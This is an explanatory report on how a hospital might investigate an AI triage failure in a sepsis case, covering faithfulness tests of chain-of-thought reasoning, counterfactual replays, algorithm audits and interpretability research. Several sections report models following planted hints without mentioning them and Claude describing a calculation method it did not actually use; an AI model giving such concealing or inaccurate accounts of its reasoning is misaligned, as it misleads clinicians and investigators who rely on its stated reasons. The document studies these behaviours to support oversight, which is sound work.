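|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Claude chose the hinted option about as often when its answer mentioned the hint (80.4%) as when it did not (79.6%), so a mention did not show whether Claude had followed the hint. When the hint was right, none of Claude's 100 answers mentioned it.

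The low rates of acknowledgement have two possible explanations besides concealment. The software that counted mentions searched for set phrases such as "based on the hint" and could miss subtler wording, so Afolabi and colleagues treat its counts as minimums. Four sentences also leave little room to describe every influence. Following a hint is also less surprising than it looks, because developers train these models to follow instructions and the hint came in the same message as the question.

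The result still matters for the sepsis case because the language model's prompt included the triage system's low score. The score is legitimate evidence, unlike an arbitrary hint, but it also points towards one answer. If the model simply adopted the score, the hint test suggests that its stated reasons might not mention it.

Afolabi and colleagues also tested a subtler influence, the position of the correct answer. They showed the models three worked examples in which the correct answer was always option B, then asked a question with a different correct option. The models chose B in only 1% or 2% of cases. Earlier work, including Turpin and colleagues' study, had found models susceptible to the position of the answer. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a weakness reported in one model affects the one under investigation.

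Ji and colleagues (2025) built a larger medical hint test called MedOmni-45. According to Afolabi and colleagues, it uses seven types of hint and measures accuracy, whether the chain of thought acknowledges a biased cue, and whether the model resists a misleading one. Ji and colleagues found a consistent trade-off between safety and performance, and no model did well on both.

### Removing the facts behind a reason

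Ablation removes one piece of information and checks whether the output changes. Afolabi and colleagues had each model answer a question in up to five steps, with each step quoting the words of the question that it relied on. They then replaced one quotation at a time with the word "REDACTED" and asked again. Their main measure, causal density, is the average share of steps whose removal changes the answer:

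Causal density = (1/N) Σᵢ [ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ 1(aᵢₜ ≠ aᵢ) ]

N is the number of questions, and Tᵢ is the number of steps in the answer to question i. The model's original answer is aᵢ, and aᵢₜ is its answer after the words quoted in step t are removed. The term 1(aᵢₜ ≠ aᵢ) equals 1 if the answer changed and 0 otherwise. If one of four removals changes the answer to a question, that question contributes 0.25 to the average. The results were 0.10 for ChatGPT, 0.11 for Gemini and 0.12 for Claude, so roughly one removal in ten changed an answer.

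Two further measures separate harmful changes from helpful ones. The damage rate is the average share of removals that made the answer wrong on questions the model first answered correctly. The rescue rate is the average share that made the answer right on questions it first got wrong. For ChatGPT, the damage rate was 5% and the rescue rate 31%. The rescue rate was higher for all three models, though the difference was statistically clear only for ChatGPT. Afolabi and colleagues take this to mean that removals helped more often than they harmed, and that the stated steps were therefore probably rationalisations.

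That conclusion does not follow, because the two rates cover different numbers of questions. ChatGPT initially answered 92 questions correctly and eight incorrectly. Damaging 5% of the 92 correct answers is equivalent to losing 4.6, while rescuing 31% of the eight incorrect answers is equivalent to gaining 2.5. The removals therefore did more harm than good, which matches the fall in ChatGPT's accuracy from 92% to 90%. A rescue also counts in favour of a stated reason, because if a misleading symptom led the model to a wrong diagnosis and the model cited that symptom, removing it should correct the diagnosis.

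The method can also miss a second mention of the fact it is meant to remove. One example describes a baby with recurrent bacterial infections, pale skin, silver hair and abnormal white blood cells, which suggest a rare inherited disorder called Chediak-Higashi syndrome. The researchers redacted "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still said that the baby had been in hospital several times because of bacterial infections. An unchanged answer would therefore show only that the model did not need both mentions.

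### The newborn example

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested six other models on 150 MedQA questions. Each model gave an answer and listed the clinical concepts behind it. The researchers deleted each concept's explicit mention from the question, asked again, and calculated a causal faithfulness score (CFS):

CFS(q, m) = |{c ∈ C : A(q without c) ≠ A(q)}| / |C|

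The score is the number of deletions that changed the model's answer to a question, divided by the number of concepts the model cited for that question.

In the worked example, a newborn girl has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Her mother has a history of alcohol use disorder and took lithium in pregnancy. Asked to choose the most likely finding on further tests, GPT-4o-mini picks a low level of parathyroid hormone, which fits a genetic condition called DiGeorge syndrome, and cites five concepts. Deleting the references to the heart defect, to DiGeorge syndrome or to hypoparathyroidism (too little parathyroid hormone) changes the answer, but deleting those to the jaw and palate or to the mother's substance use does not. Three of the five deletions change the answer, so the score is 0.60.

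Two of those three changes are doubtful. DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism are the model's conclusions, and the case as printed doesn't mention either among the baby's findings. The researchers may have had nothing to delete, in which case the model changed its answer to the same question. Or they may have deleted the answer option about parathyroid hormone, in which case the model had to choose another one. In either case, the change would not show that a fact about the baby had influenced the original answer. The score would be one in three if it counted only the three concepts that describe the case.

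Across all the models and questions, Bolla and colleagues found that 23.3% of cited concepts changed the answer when deleted. The share was lowest for symptoms, at 19.2%, and highest for anatomical findings, at 31.8%, although the simple rules used to sort the concepts may have misclassified some. Correct answers had an average score of 0.212, compared with 0.398 for incorrect ones. The researchers suggest that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and then add plausible clinical language. They also warn that a deletion can disturb the rest of the question or leave other cues in place, so the score may be too high or too low.

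### What the deletion scores miss

Measuring the effect of deleting one reason at a time underestimates the reasons' influence when either of two is enough. Suppose a language model uses both a reassuring triage note and a low risk score to recommend low priority, but either would be sufficient. If investigators delete only the note or only the risk score, the recommendation stays the same, so each reason's measured effect is zero. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, make the same criticism of Afolabi and colleagues' design, which cannot distinguish an unnecessary step from one that repeats information elsewhere in the question.

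Deleting both reasons together would show their effect. Five cited facts can be deleted in 31 combinations, few enough to test them all. The Shapley formula used for risk scores would then give the note and the score equal credit, because each changes the result when the other is absent.

This problem may explain part of the gap between correct and incorrect answers. A straightforward case usually contains several signs of the same disease, so the model can still answer correctly without one of them. Results by difficulty fit that explanation. One of the six models, MiniMax-M2.5, scored 0.035 on questions that most models answered correctly and 0.382 on the hardest group, although that group had only 23 questions. So a low score may mean only that the evidence for the diagnosis was strong.

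Random variation between runs causes the opposite error, since some answers would have changed even if nobody had deleted anything. For example, when the researchers reworded the newborn question three times, intending to keep the clinical content the same, GPT-4o-mini changed its answer once, to a deletion on chromosome 5.

Neither medical study reports re-running the unaltered questions as a control for its deletions. But Bolla and colleagues asked every question ten times for a separate measure of consistency, which allows a rough estimate of how often answers change without a deletion. If a model gives its most common answer in 73% of runs, at least 27% of new runs will differ from whatever it answered before. The table compares that minimum with the share of deletions that changed the answer.

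| Model | Minimum change expected without any deletion | Change after deletions |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 4% | 23% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32-billion-parameter version) | 8% | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 9% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 17% | 28% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 27% | 28% |

The comparison assumes that the deletion runs used the same temperature as the repeated runs. If they did, chance could account for almost all of OpenBioLLM's score and most of MiniMax's, but only a small part of MedGemma's. Chance would also help explain why incorrect answers scored higher, since models tend to be less consistent on questions they get wrong. Bolla and colleagues found that the more consistently a model answered a question, the lower its faithfulness score (a rank correlation of −0.47). They see this as a warning that consistency can hide shortcuts, but random variation would produce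 the same pattern.

One error raises the estimate and the other lowers it, so neither 10% nor 23.3% reliably estimates how many stated reasons matter. Investigators need many runs of both versions of the prompt to separate a real effect from chance. If the original prompt produces "low priority" in 97 of 100 runs and the version without the risk score does so in 55 of 100, the score clearly matters, but one run of each could easily show no difference.

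According to Bolla and colleagues, *Walk the Talk?* (Matton and colleagues, 2025) takes a more elaborate approach, in which a second language model writes realistic alternative versions of a question and a statistical model estimates how much each concept affects the answer. A version in which the baby has a normal palate reads like an ordinary case, whereas a question with information removed looks unnatural, like a breast scan with a black patch. Afolabi and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that this unnatural look has little effect on a model's answers, but accept that they cannot rule out an effect. In Matton and colleagues' approach, the second model might change other details by mistake, so someone has to check its versions.

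### Exam questions and patient records

Hospital records are longer and more repetitive than exam questions, whose authors choose nearly every detail for a purpose. The sepsis patient's pulse might appear in the ambulance notes, the triage form and every set of observations, so deleting one entry would probably change nothing. An investigator who adapts these tests to hospital records has to remove or alter a fact wherever it appears.

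The MedQA exam questions are public, so they may be in a model's training data. Bedi and colleagues (2025), whose work Afolabi and colleagues summarise, replaced the correct answers with "None of the other answers". Every model's accuracy fell substantially, which suggests that the models relied partly on familiar patterns. A model that recognises a question can answer it without using the facts it cites, so its stated reasons might be less faithful on the exam than for a new patient.

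The difference could also be in the opposite direction, because a real record contains more irrelevant material that could influence a model. Jiang and colleagues cite research in which a leading model's success on exam questions only weakly predicted its success on real cases. The ranking of models could even reverse. Their review of how to assess clinical reasoning found only one clinical ablation study, by Afolabi and colleagues, and no test of faithfulness on free-text answers about long patient records. Bolla and colleagues provide a second study, but it also uses multiple-choice questions.

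Readers are unlikely to make up for the lack of tests by judging the text themselves. Afolabi and colleagues had five doctors and ten laypeople rate the three models' replies to 30 medical questions from an online forum. The doctors rated ChatGPT as the most accurate, while the laypeople rated all three favourably and about equally. Neither group could tell from a reply what had produced it.

Agreement between models is also poor evidence. Bolla and colleagues found that pairs of models chose the same answer 81.2% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. Repeated runs of the same model shared only about 3% to 13% of cited concepts. Some of these differences may be in wording. If the hospital re-runs its language model and gets different reasons, the investigators cannot infer that the original reasons were false.

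### The case for chains of thought

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model's answer depends on a vast number of calculations, and any readable explanation has to leave most of them out. A doctor who writes "admitted for pneumonia" also leaves out most of what influenced her, but that doesn't make her note false.

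Zaman and Srivastava compared hint tests with other measures of faithfulness on multi-step questions. For some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed the other measures. When the models were allowed to generate more text, the rate at which they mentioned the hint rose to as much as 90% in some settings. The hint could also affect the answer through a chain that never mentioned it, for example by changing which arguments the model wrote down. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that failing to mention the hint does not prove a chain unfaithful, but they do not claim that every chain is faithful.

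Their argument weakens the headline figures from hint tests, including Afolabi and colleagues' results with answers of two to four sentences. It is less useful to an investigator, who has one text from one evening and needs to know about the influence it may have left out. If the language model relied on the low risk score and wrote only about the pulse, its rationale might count as incomplete rather than unfaithful, but the nurse could still have mistaken the score and the model's answer for two independent opinions.

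Hao and colleagues' experiment gives investigators reason to value chains of thought as well as to doubt later explanations. Planting one sentence in the chain changed most of the answers, so what a model writes there can strongly affect its conclusion. The raw chain may therefore have helped cause the answer under investigation, which an explanation written a month later could not have done.

A reply to the Anthropic researchers' post on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* adds that the tests used very simple influences. A model can notice and adopt a hint in a single pass through its network, without writing anything down. To solve a problem that takes many dependent steps, it would have to write the intermediate results in its chain of thought, where an overseer could read them.

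The chain is therefore worth taking seriously in some clinical cases. If a language model calculates a child's drug dose from weight, kidney function and two earlier doses, the chain may well show where the calculation went wrong, and anyone can check the arithmetic. The sepsis case took only one step, from a low risk score to "low priority", so it is the kind of case in which what decided the answer is most likely to be missing from the chain.

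### What an investigator may infer

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends testing whether a reasoning trace represents the process behind the answer before using it as evidence. Until the hospital has run that test, some inferences from the trace are much safer than others.

The safest conclusions concern facts that investigators can check in the saved inputs. Suppose the rationale had cited a normal lactate result, but the model's input contained no lactate test. The investigators could conclude, without knowing how the model works internally, that this reason did not come from the patient's data. They would also have found a fault that might affect other patients. The "normal heart rate" in the rationale does match the input, but that does not show that the heart rate affected the recommendation.

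If the raw chain of thought contains "Triage model: low risk" before the recommendation, this shows only that the risk score was part of the text from which the model generated its answer. The investigators should then test early whether the score affected the recommendation. They should not assume that it was decisive, since Claude followed wrong hints equally often whether or not it mentioned them. If the chain does not mention the score, they should test it anyway, because every hint study described here found influences that the models did not mention.

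Investigators may still want to question the model, since this takes little effort and may suggest a cause that nobody has considered. They should ask a neutral question, withhold the outcome, repeat the question several times and keep all the replies. An idea that appears in most of the replies may be worth testing early, but it could still be wrong, because a model can give the same plausible but false account every time.

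The hospital can report that the nurse's screen showed a recommendation citing a normal heart rate. It should not report that the heart rate led to the recommendation unless re-running the model on the woman's record with a different heart rate supports that.

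## Finding the cause by re-running and testing the system

Re-running the language model with a different heart rate is an experiment whose result does not depend on the reasons the model gave. The investigators in the sepsis case would first run the woman's unchanged record many times to see how much the recommendation varies. They would then change the heart rate, test it in combination with other suspected causes, and run the records of similar patients to see whether the fault is general.

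### Replaying the record with a different pulse

Suppose the hospital saved the inputs and settings, the same versions of both models are still available, and the vendor lets the hospital submit test records to the triage model. In these invented results, the triage model returns the same low score every time. The language model, which chooses its words partly at random, recommends low priority in 80 of 100 runs and urgent review in the other 20. Low priority was therefore the system's usual recommendation for this record, but a second run that evening might have given the nurse a recommendation for urgent review.

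The woman's recorded pulse was 84 beats a minute. Before the investigators run the system again, a doctor estimates what her pulse would have been without the beta-blocker, say 120. If the investigators chose the value later, they could keep trying numbers until one gave the result they expected. The estimate is uncertain, so they also plan runs at 105 and 135.

The altered record has to make clinical sense. The investigators change the pulse wherever it appears, along with phrases such as "pulse not raised" and any warning score that staff calculated from the pulse. Otherwise the language model might respond to the contradiction instead of the new pulse. The risk score also depends on the pulse, so they run the triage model on the altered record and give the language model the new score.

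Whether to change the medication list is harder to decide. Beta-blockers also lower blood pressure, so to test what would have happened if she had not taken the drug, the investigators would have to change her blood pressure and delete the drug from the list. They can test whether the normal pulse lowered her priority by changing only the pulse and whatever staff or software derived from it. They start with this second test because it isolates one input and is believable, since a patient on a beta-blocker can still have a fast pulse.

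Investigators also need a control, because any edit might change the model's recommendation. They could change the ambulance's call sign in as many places as they changed the pulse. If that alone cut the low-priority recommendations from 80 to 50 in 100 runs, they could not attribute a similar fall to the pulse. If the control made no difference but a pulse of 120 cut the low-priority recommendations to 20, they would have evidence that the pulse affected the recommendation.

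### What the runs show about that evening

The fall from 80 to 20 shows that the pulse strongly affects the system's output for this record. The investigators also want to know about the one recommendation the nurse received, and whether it would have been different with a fast pulse. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call the chance of this the probability of necessity (PN):

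PN = P(Yₓ′ = false | X = true, Y = true)

Here X means that the record shows a normal pulse, and Y means that the system recommends low priority. Yₓ′ is what the system would have recommended if the record had shown the fast pulse. PN is the probability that the system would not have recommended low priority if the record had shown the fast pulse, given that the record showed a normal pulse and the system did recommend low priority.

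Nobody can observe this directly, because the software ran that evening with only one pulse. The counts still limit what PN can be. Imagine doing each of the 100 runs twice with the same random draws, once with each pulse. With the normal pulse, 80 runs recommend low priority. With the fast pulse, only 20 do. Even if all 20 are among the original 80, the other 60 must have changed, and 60 out of 80 is 75%:

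PN ≥ [P(y | x) − P(y | x′)] / P(y | x) = (0.80 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.75

At the other extreme, all 20 could be runs that recommended urgent review with the normal pulse. Then all 80 low-priority runs would have changed, and PN would be 1. The results fit any PN from 0.75 to 1.

PN is exactly 0.75 only if a fast pulse never changes the recommendation from urgent review to low priority, an assumption called monotonicity. This assumption makes medical sense, but it might not hold for a language model, because even a small change to the prompt can alter the model's whole answer. The investigators should therefore report that the probability is at least 75%.

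Even the lower bound is valid only if, apart from the pulse, the two sets of runs don't differ in anything that affects the recommendation. Tian and Pearl call this condition exogeneity, or no confounding. The investigators largely ensure it by setting the pulse themselves, but it could fail if they ran the original record on a quiet server at night and the altered one on a busy server at noon. Alternating between the two records avoids this problem. Comparing past patients with fast and normal pulses would not meet the condition, because those patients also differ in how ill they are. The bound describes the system as replayed, so it applies to that evening only if the system's version and settings match those used then.

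Chance also affects the counts. With 100 runs of each version, the 95% confidence interval for the lower bound is roughly 0.63 to 0.83. If the investigators had stopped at ten runs of each and got counts of eight and two, the estimate would still be 0.75, but the interval would run from about 0.10 to 0.93. With 1,000 runs of each and the same proportions, it would be 0.72 to 0.78. Runs cost little, so investigators rarely have a good reason to stop at ten.

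Real triage scales have more than two levels. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends the method to ordered outcomes and reproduces Tian and Pearl's bounds when the outcome has only two levels. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows the bounds by using partial knowledge of how the variables affect one another. In a hospital inquiry, a mismatched software version or an incoherent record would probably distort the answer more than the choice of formula would.

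The 0.75 is the minimum probability that the normal pulse caused the low-priority recommendation, not that it caused the septic shock. The two are easy to confuse because the normal pulse made that recommendation four times as likely, and Tian and Pearl note that courts have often accepted a doubled risk as grounds for legal responsibility. But the nurse might have given the woman low priority anyway, and earlier treatment might have failed. Suppose a recommendation of urgent review would have led the nurse to call a senior doctor with a probability of 60%, and a prompt call would have prevented the shock with a probability of 50%. The probability that the normal pulse caused the shock through the recommendation would then be between 0.75 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 22.5% and 1 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%. The replay provides only the first number in each calculation, so the other two have to come from evidence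 about the staff and the illness.

### Separating the pulse from the risk score

The altered record contained two changes that the language model could read, a fast pulse and a higher risk score. To separate their effects, the investigators also run two versions with only one change each. The table gives the number of low-priority recommendations in 100 runs of each version.

| | Original low risk score | Score recalculated for the fast pulse |
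|---|---|---|
| Normal pulse in the record | 80 | 30 |
| Fast pulse in the record | 70 | 20 |

Changing only the score removes 50 of the 80 low-priority recommendations, while changing only the pulse removes 10. The difference of 10 could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval about −2 to 22). On these figures, the pulse affected the recommendations mainly through the triage model's score. The rationale on the nurse's screen cited the normal heart rate, which was a real cause, but left out the score.

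The hospital can use this result to choose a remedy. Correcting the triage model, or withholding its score from the language model for these patients, is more likely to work than warning the language model about beta-blockers, which might do little.

The mixed versions are less realistic than the other two because a score calculated from a normal pulse would not usually appear alongside a fast one, though this can happen if the pulse rises after the software calculates the score. The investigators should still base their main finding on the comparison of the two coherent versions and use the mixed versions to work out how the pulse affected the decision.

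If the vendor refuses all access to the triage model, the hospital can still give the language model a range of invented risk scores. That would show how strongly the recommendation depends on the score, but not how much the woman's pulse had lowered the score.

### From one patient to a failure mode

In *The medical algorithmic audit*, Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) distinguish an error, which may happen once, from a failure mode, a tendency to go wrong under certain conditions. They also count as an error a correct output that the system clearly reached by a flawed route, such as diagnosing skin cancer from a surgeon's pen marks, because the system is likely to fail on later patients. The woman's low score is an error, but if the model repeatedly scores patients too low when their drugs slow the heart, it has a failure mode that puts other patients at risk.

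The audit has five stages, adapted from a general framework for auditing AI. In scoping, auditors define what the system is for and which outcomes would be unacceptable. In mapping, they trace the data through the system and the patient through the clinic, and list the ways each could go wrong. The third stage is collecting the model's documentation, past evaluations and suitable data, and the fourth is testing. The final stage, reflection, leads to actions such as changing a threshold, adding human checks or withdrawing the system.

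To decide which risks to examine first, auditors can rank them by severity, frequency and the chance that someone will notice the failure in time. Liu and colleagues describe an audit of software that detects hip fractures. The auditors scored severity from 1 to 4, with 4 for failures that could injure or kill, and frequency from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). They left out the chance of noticing because staff could not easily have detected most of the failures. Liu and colleagues warn that the combined score only ranks risks and does not measure safety.

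In the sepsis case, mapping would extend the search beyond beta-blockers. Other heart drugs can slow the pulse, and some pacemakers keep it steady, so patients with either might get falsely low scores for the same reason. The mapping should also cover the hospital's process, since a medication list that arrives late can cause a sound model to make errors. Liu and colleagues note that people who don't understand an AI system may blame its design for every error, including those that come from poor input data or misuse.

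Testing starts with the known errors. Auditors read missed cases and false alarms, looking for features they share and for surprising mistakes, such as missing a fracture that any doctor would see. They should also read correctly handled cases, because a feature shared by every missed patient means little if most other patients have it too.

Next, the investigators measure error rates in subgroups. Suppose the hospital treated 400 other patients with sepsis last year, 80 of them on beta-blockers. The triage model rated 32 of the 80 (40%) as low risk, but only 48 of the remaining 320 (15%). The drug's effect on pulse may not fully explain this gap, because patients on beta-blockers also tend to be older and may have less obvious symptoms. The investigators can check by replacing the 80 patients' recorded pulses with those they would probably have had without the drug, then running the model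 again. If the number rated low risk falls from 32 to about 12 (15%), the pulse could explain the whole gap. If it stays near 32, the model has some other difficulty with these patients.

An auditor who compares enough subgroups will find a gap somewhere by chance, so Liu and colleagues treat subgroup results as hypotheses to test in a larger sample. The beta-blocker comparison is more reliable because the investigators chose it before looking at the data and excluded the woman whose case had suggested it.

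A model can perform well overall but poorly for a subgroup. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* describes an audit of two models meant to prompt conversations about patients' wishes for future care. In every setting, clinicians had also judged at least 76% of the flagged patients suitable for these conversations. But one model tended to miss more of the Hispanic or Latino men whose records listed their race as "Other".

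Adversarial testing means deliberately altering inputs to induce errors. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* used an automated attacker that rewrote medical cases with distracting stories, misleading bait or physiologically impossible details. All the models it tested lacked robustness, including o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, though newer models may do better. In the sepsis case, a tester might add "patient comfortable, chatting with her daughter" to the triage note and check whether the system assigns a lower priority. The attacks are designed to expose weaknesses, so their success rate does not estimate how often the system fails with ordinary patients.

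Most of this work does not require the vendor's code. Liu and colleagues write that auditors can get most of the benefit of full access by submitting new cases and examining the outputs, which they call a black box audit. They say developers should make this possible. They consider access to the full training data a low priority, since a model can make almost no errors on that data and still perform badly in a hospital. A description of the patients in the data is more useful. It may be harder to find out which patients had the disease, because hospitals do not routinely confirm every diagnosis.

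The hip-fracture audit shows why this effort can be worthwhile. According to the editorial *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (2022), the auditors found several failure modes and a fall in the share of fractures detected at the threshold the developers had chosen in advance. They found these problems before the software reached the clinic. An investigator usually arrives after a patient has been harmed, and so has to work from one failure to the general pattern.

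### What testing revealed about the Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic records, released a sepsis model in 2018 that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. In 2021, a validation led by Andrew Wong of the University of Michigan found that the model was only modestly good at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it. According to *Toward universal representations of the living*, the predicted risks were also poorly calibrated, meaning they did not match how often patients developed sepsis, and the model missed many cases while producing many alerts. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research on admitted patients in which the model detected 33% of sepsis cases at the standard thresholds, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

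An investigator who studied only one missed patient could not have learned how often the model missed cases, because a model that misses two cases in three and one that misses one in fifty can both miss the same patient. Studying a missed case would not have revealed the model's false alarms either. The patient's chart also would not have shown that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. This was a weakness in its design because a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects infection, so the model could be right about a patient without giving the doctor any new information.

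Later studies confirmed that the model was weak on average but found that its accuracy varied widely. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies with 922,754 patients or hospital stays and got 0.65, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites results from 0.47 to 0.83, so a hospital could not assume that a figure from elsewhere applied to its own patients.

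Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and each hospital can adjust it with its own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. To compare the sites, they set the threshold at each one so that the model detected 60% of sepsis cases.

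| Health system | AUROC | Score needed to detect 60% of cases | Share of flagged encounters with sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But at these thresholds the new version still misses 40% of cases by design. A score of 20 would raise an alert in Michigan but not at the other three sites. An investigator who finds that a patient's score fell below the threshold therefore has to ask who chose that threshold and what rate of missed cases they had accepted.

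The last column matters most for emergency triage. Epic advises against relying on scores in the first hour until the results of a complete blood count, a standard test, are back. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a complete blood count. An emergency department that sorts patients on arrival may be using the score when its developer considers it unreliable.

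The study could also miss patients like the woman in the sepsis case, because it counted someone as having sepsis only if staff had taken cultures and given antibiotics. If both the model and the staff missed a patient's sepsis throughout, the study would not count it as a missed case. Wong and colleagues found no major unexplained differences in the results by age, sex, race or ethnicity, but they did not report results by medication. The new model could therefore have a problem with beta-blockers that does not appear in their figures.

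Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original despite years of published evidence against it. Before citing either set of results, an investigator should check which version was running.

### Tracing the computation inside a model

Replays show which inputs changed a recommendation, but not how the model used them. A language model might behave identically in every run whether it never registered the possibility of sepsis or registered it and then favoured a milder explanation. Researchers are developing ways to tell these cases apart by studying a model's internal activity.

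In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic did this with one of the company's own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which newer models have since replaced. They first built an approximate copy in which 30 million "features" stood in for much of the original's machinery. Here, a feature is a pattern of internal activity that often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as a symptom. For each prompt, they drew a graph of how the active features influenced one another and the answer. Because the graph describes the copy, they tested it on the original model by suppressing some of the features and checking whether the answer changed as the graph predicted.

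One prompt described a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, headache, nausea, pain under the ribs on the right and mildly raised liver enzymes. When asked which one other symptom to check for, the model answered "visual disturbances". That fits pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, which the prompt had not named. Lindsey and colleagues found active features for pre-eclampsia inside the model, driven most strongly by the pregnancy and then by the blood pressure. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disease were also active. When they suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease.

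This is stronger evidence than a stated reason, because the researchers changed the supposed cause inside the model and observed the effect. In the sepsis case, a similar test might show whether the model represented sepsis at all before recommending low priority. If it did not, better information about confusion as a sign of infection might help. If it did, but the low risk score overrode that representation, the hospital would have another reason to withhold the score.

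A model's account of how it reached an answer can differ from the method it used. To add 36 and 59, Claude ran two calculations in parallel. One gave a rough total of 92, and the other gave the last digit, 5. Combining them produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. That method is also correct, but Claude had not used it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process.

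The technique is a long way from routine use in investigations. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. The copy of the model is imperfect, and even a good graph covers only a small part of what the model does. The researchers call their medical cases simple, with textbook symptoms. In a harder case, about a tired and breathless man, they could not tell from the graph whether the model was weighing one diagnosis against another.

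Outside investigators can seldom test a model's internal workings. They would need the model's weights, a way to alter its internal activity while it runs, a suitable copy to trace and specialists to interpret the results. A hospital that uses a commercial model over the internet has none of these. The company that sold it the triage product may not have them either, if it built the product on another developer's model. Open models are easier to study. *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* examined five language models and found that one of them, Llama 3.3 70B, processes most of its medical knowledge in the first half of its layers. This finding is too coarse to explain a recommendation for an individual patient.

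### Does accountability need an explanation?

Johnston and colleagues compare clinical AI to a clinician, whose thoughts also can't be observed directly. They ask for enough evidence to explain how and why the harm happened, including how the AI's output was used in the clinical decision. This doesn't require a full account of the computation, but a statement that the system was generally accurate isn't enough.

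Investigators can re-run a preserved model 100 times under almost the same conditions, changing one patient's pulse, to test the reasons it gave for its decision. They can't test a nurse's reasons this way, so the comparison is more favourable to software than it first appears.

Some writers think evidence of accuracy is enough, as it is for drugs that nobody fully understands. Similarly, according to one publication that Blackman and Veerapen review, court experts in lawsuits are less likely to need an automatically generated explanation than validation results, training information, approval documents and a chance to audit the system themselves.

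Others reply that accuracy in one place does not guarantee it in another. One example in the review is a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that had surpassed specialists during training, but at a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting left many of the photographs unusable. Another is a model that learned to treat asthma as protection against severe pneumonia, because doctors had given patients with asthma more intensive care. A test on past patients could have confirmed the model's predictions, since those with asthma had done better. But if a hospital had used the model to decide who could go home, it might have denied new patients with asthma the care that had protected earlier ones. The philosopher Alex John London answers that the model was predicting survival under existing practice, and would have learned that asthma is dangerous if it had been given data on treatment. Even if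 he is right, someone still had to notice that asthma was lowering the predicted risk.

Clinicians also worry that they could not defend a decision to follow an unexplained recommendation. If the patient is harmed, a claimant can point to the injury as proof that the recommendation was unreasonable, and the doctor has no reasoning to offer in reply. Opponents answer that doctors already rely on MRI scanners they could not explain. Blackman and Veerapen reject that comparison because the radiologists who interpret the scans understand the physics. They instead compare AI with clinical guidelines, since about half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone and doctors are still expected to weigh them against everything else they know about the patient.

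Validation evidence may be enough to defend a hospital's choice of system or a doctor's use of it, but it is not enough to explain one patient's low score. A study showing that the triage model detects 90% of sepsis cases does not show why it missed the woman's case. The investigator can still identify the cause from the replays and the tests on similar patients, without an explanation from the model.

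If the hospital cannot replay the case, it may have only validation evidence. That evidence could show that the model often scored patients on beta-blockers too low, which would support a warning to other hospitals and make the drug a likely cause of the woman's low score. The investigators should report the beta-blocker as a probable cause and say that they could not confirm it without a test on her own record.

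## Reviewing the clinician, the software and the hospital together

The replay in the sepsis case showed that the normal pulse probably produced the low-priority recommendation. The nurse could still have ignored the recommendation, and the hospital had chosen to put it on her screen. Johnston and colleagues suggest that, before anyone assigns responsibility, investigators reconstruct how the technology, the staff and their surroundings worked together during the patient's care. They call this human–AI clinical system performance.

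### What the nurse saw and had time to check

Investigators start by reconstructing what the nurse saw that evening and the conditions she was working in. They compare the saved screen with the audit log, the staffing rota and the list of patients who were waiting. Suppose she assigned the priority 21 seconds after the recommendation appeared. The text has 120 words and takes about 30 seconds to read, so she probably didn't read all of it. Eleven other patients were waiting, and the department was two nurses short.

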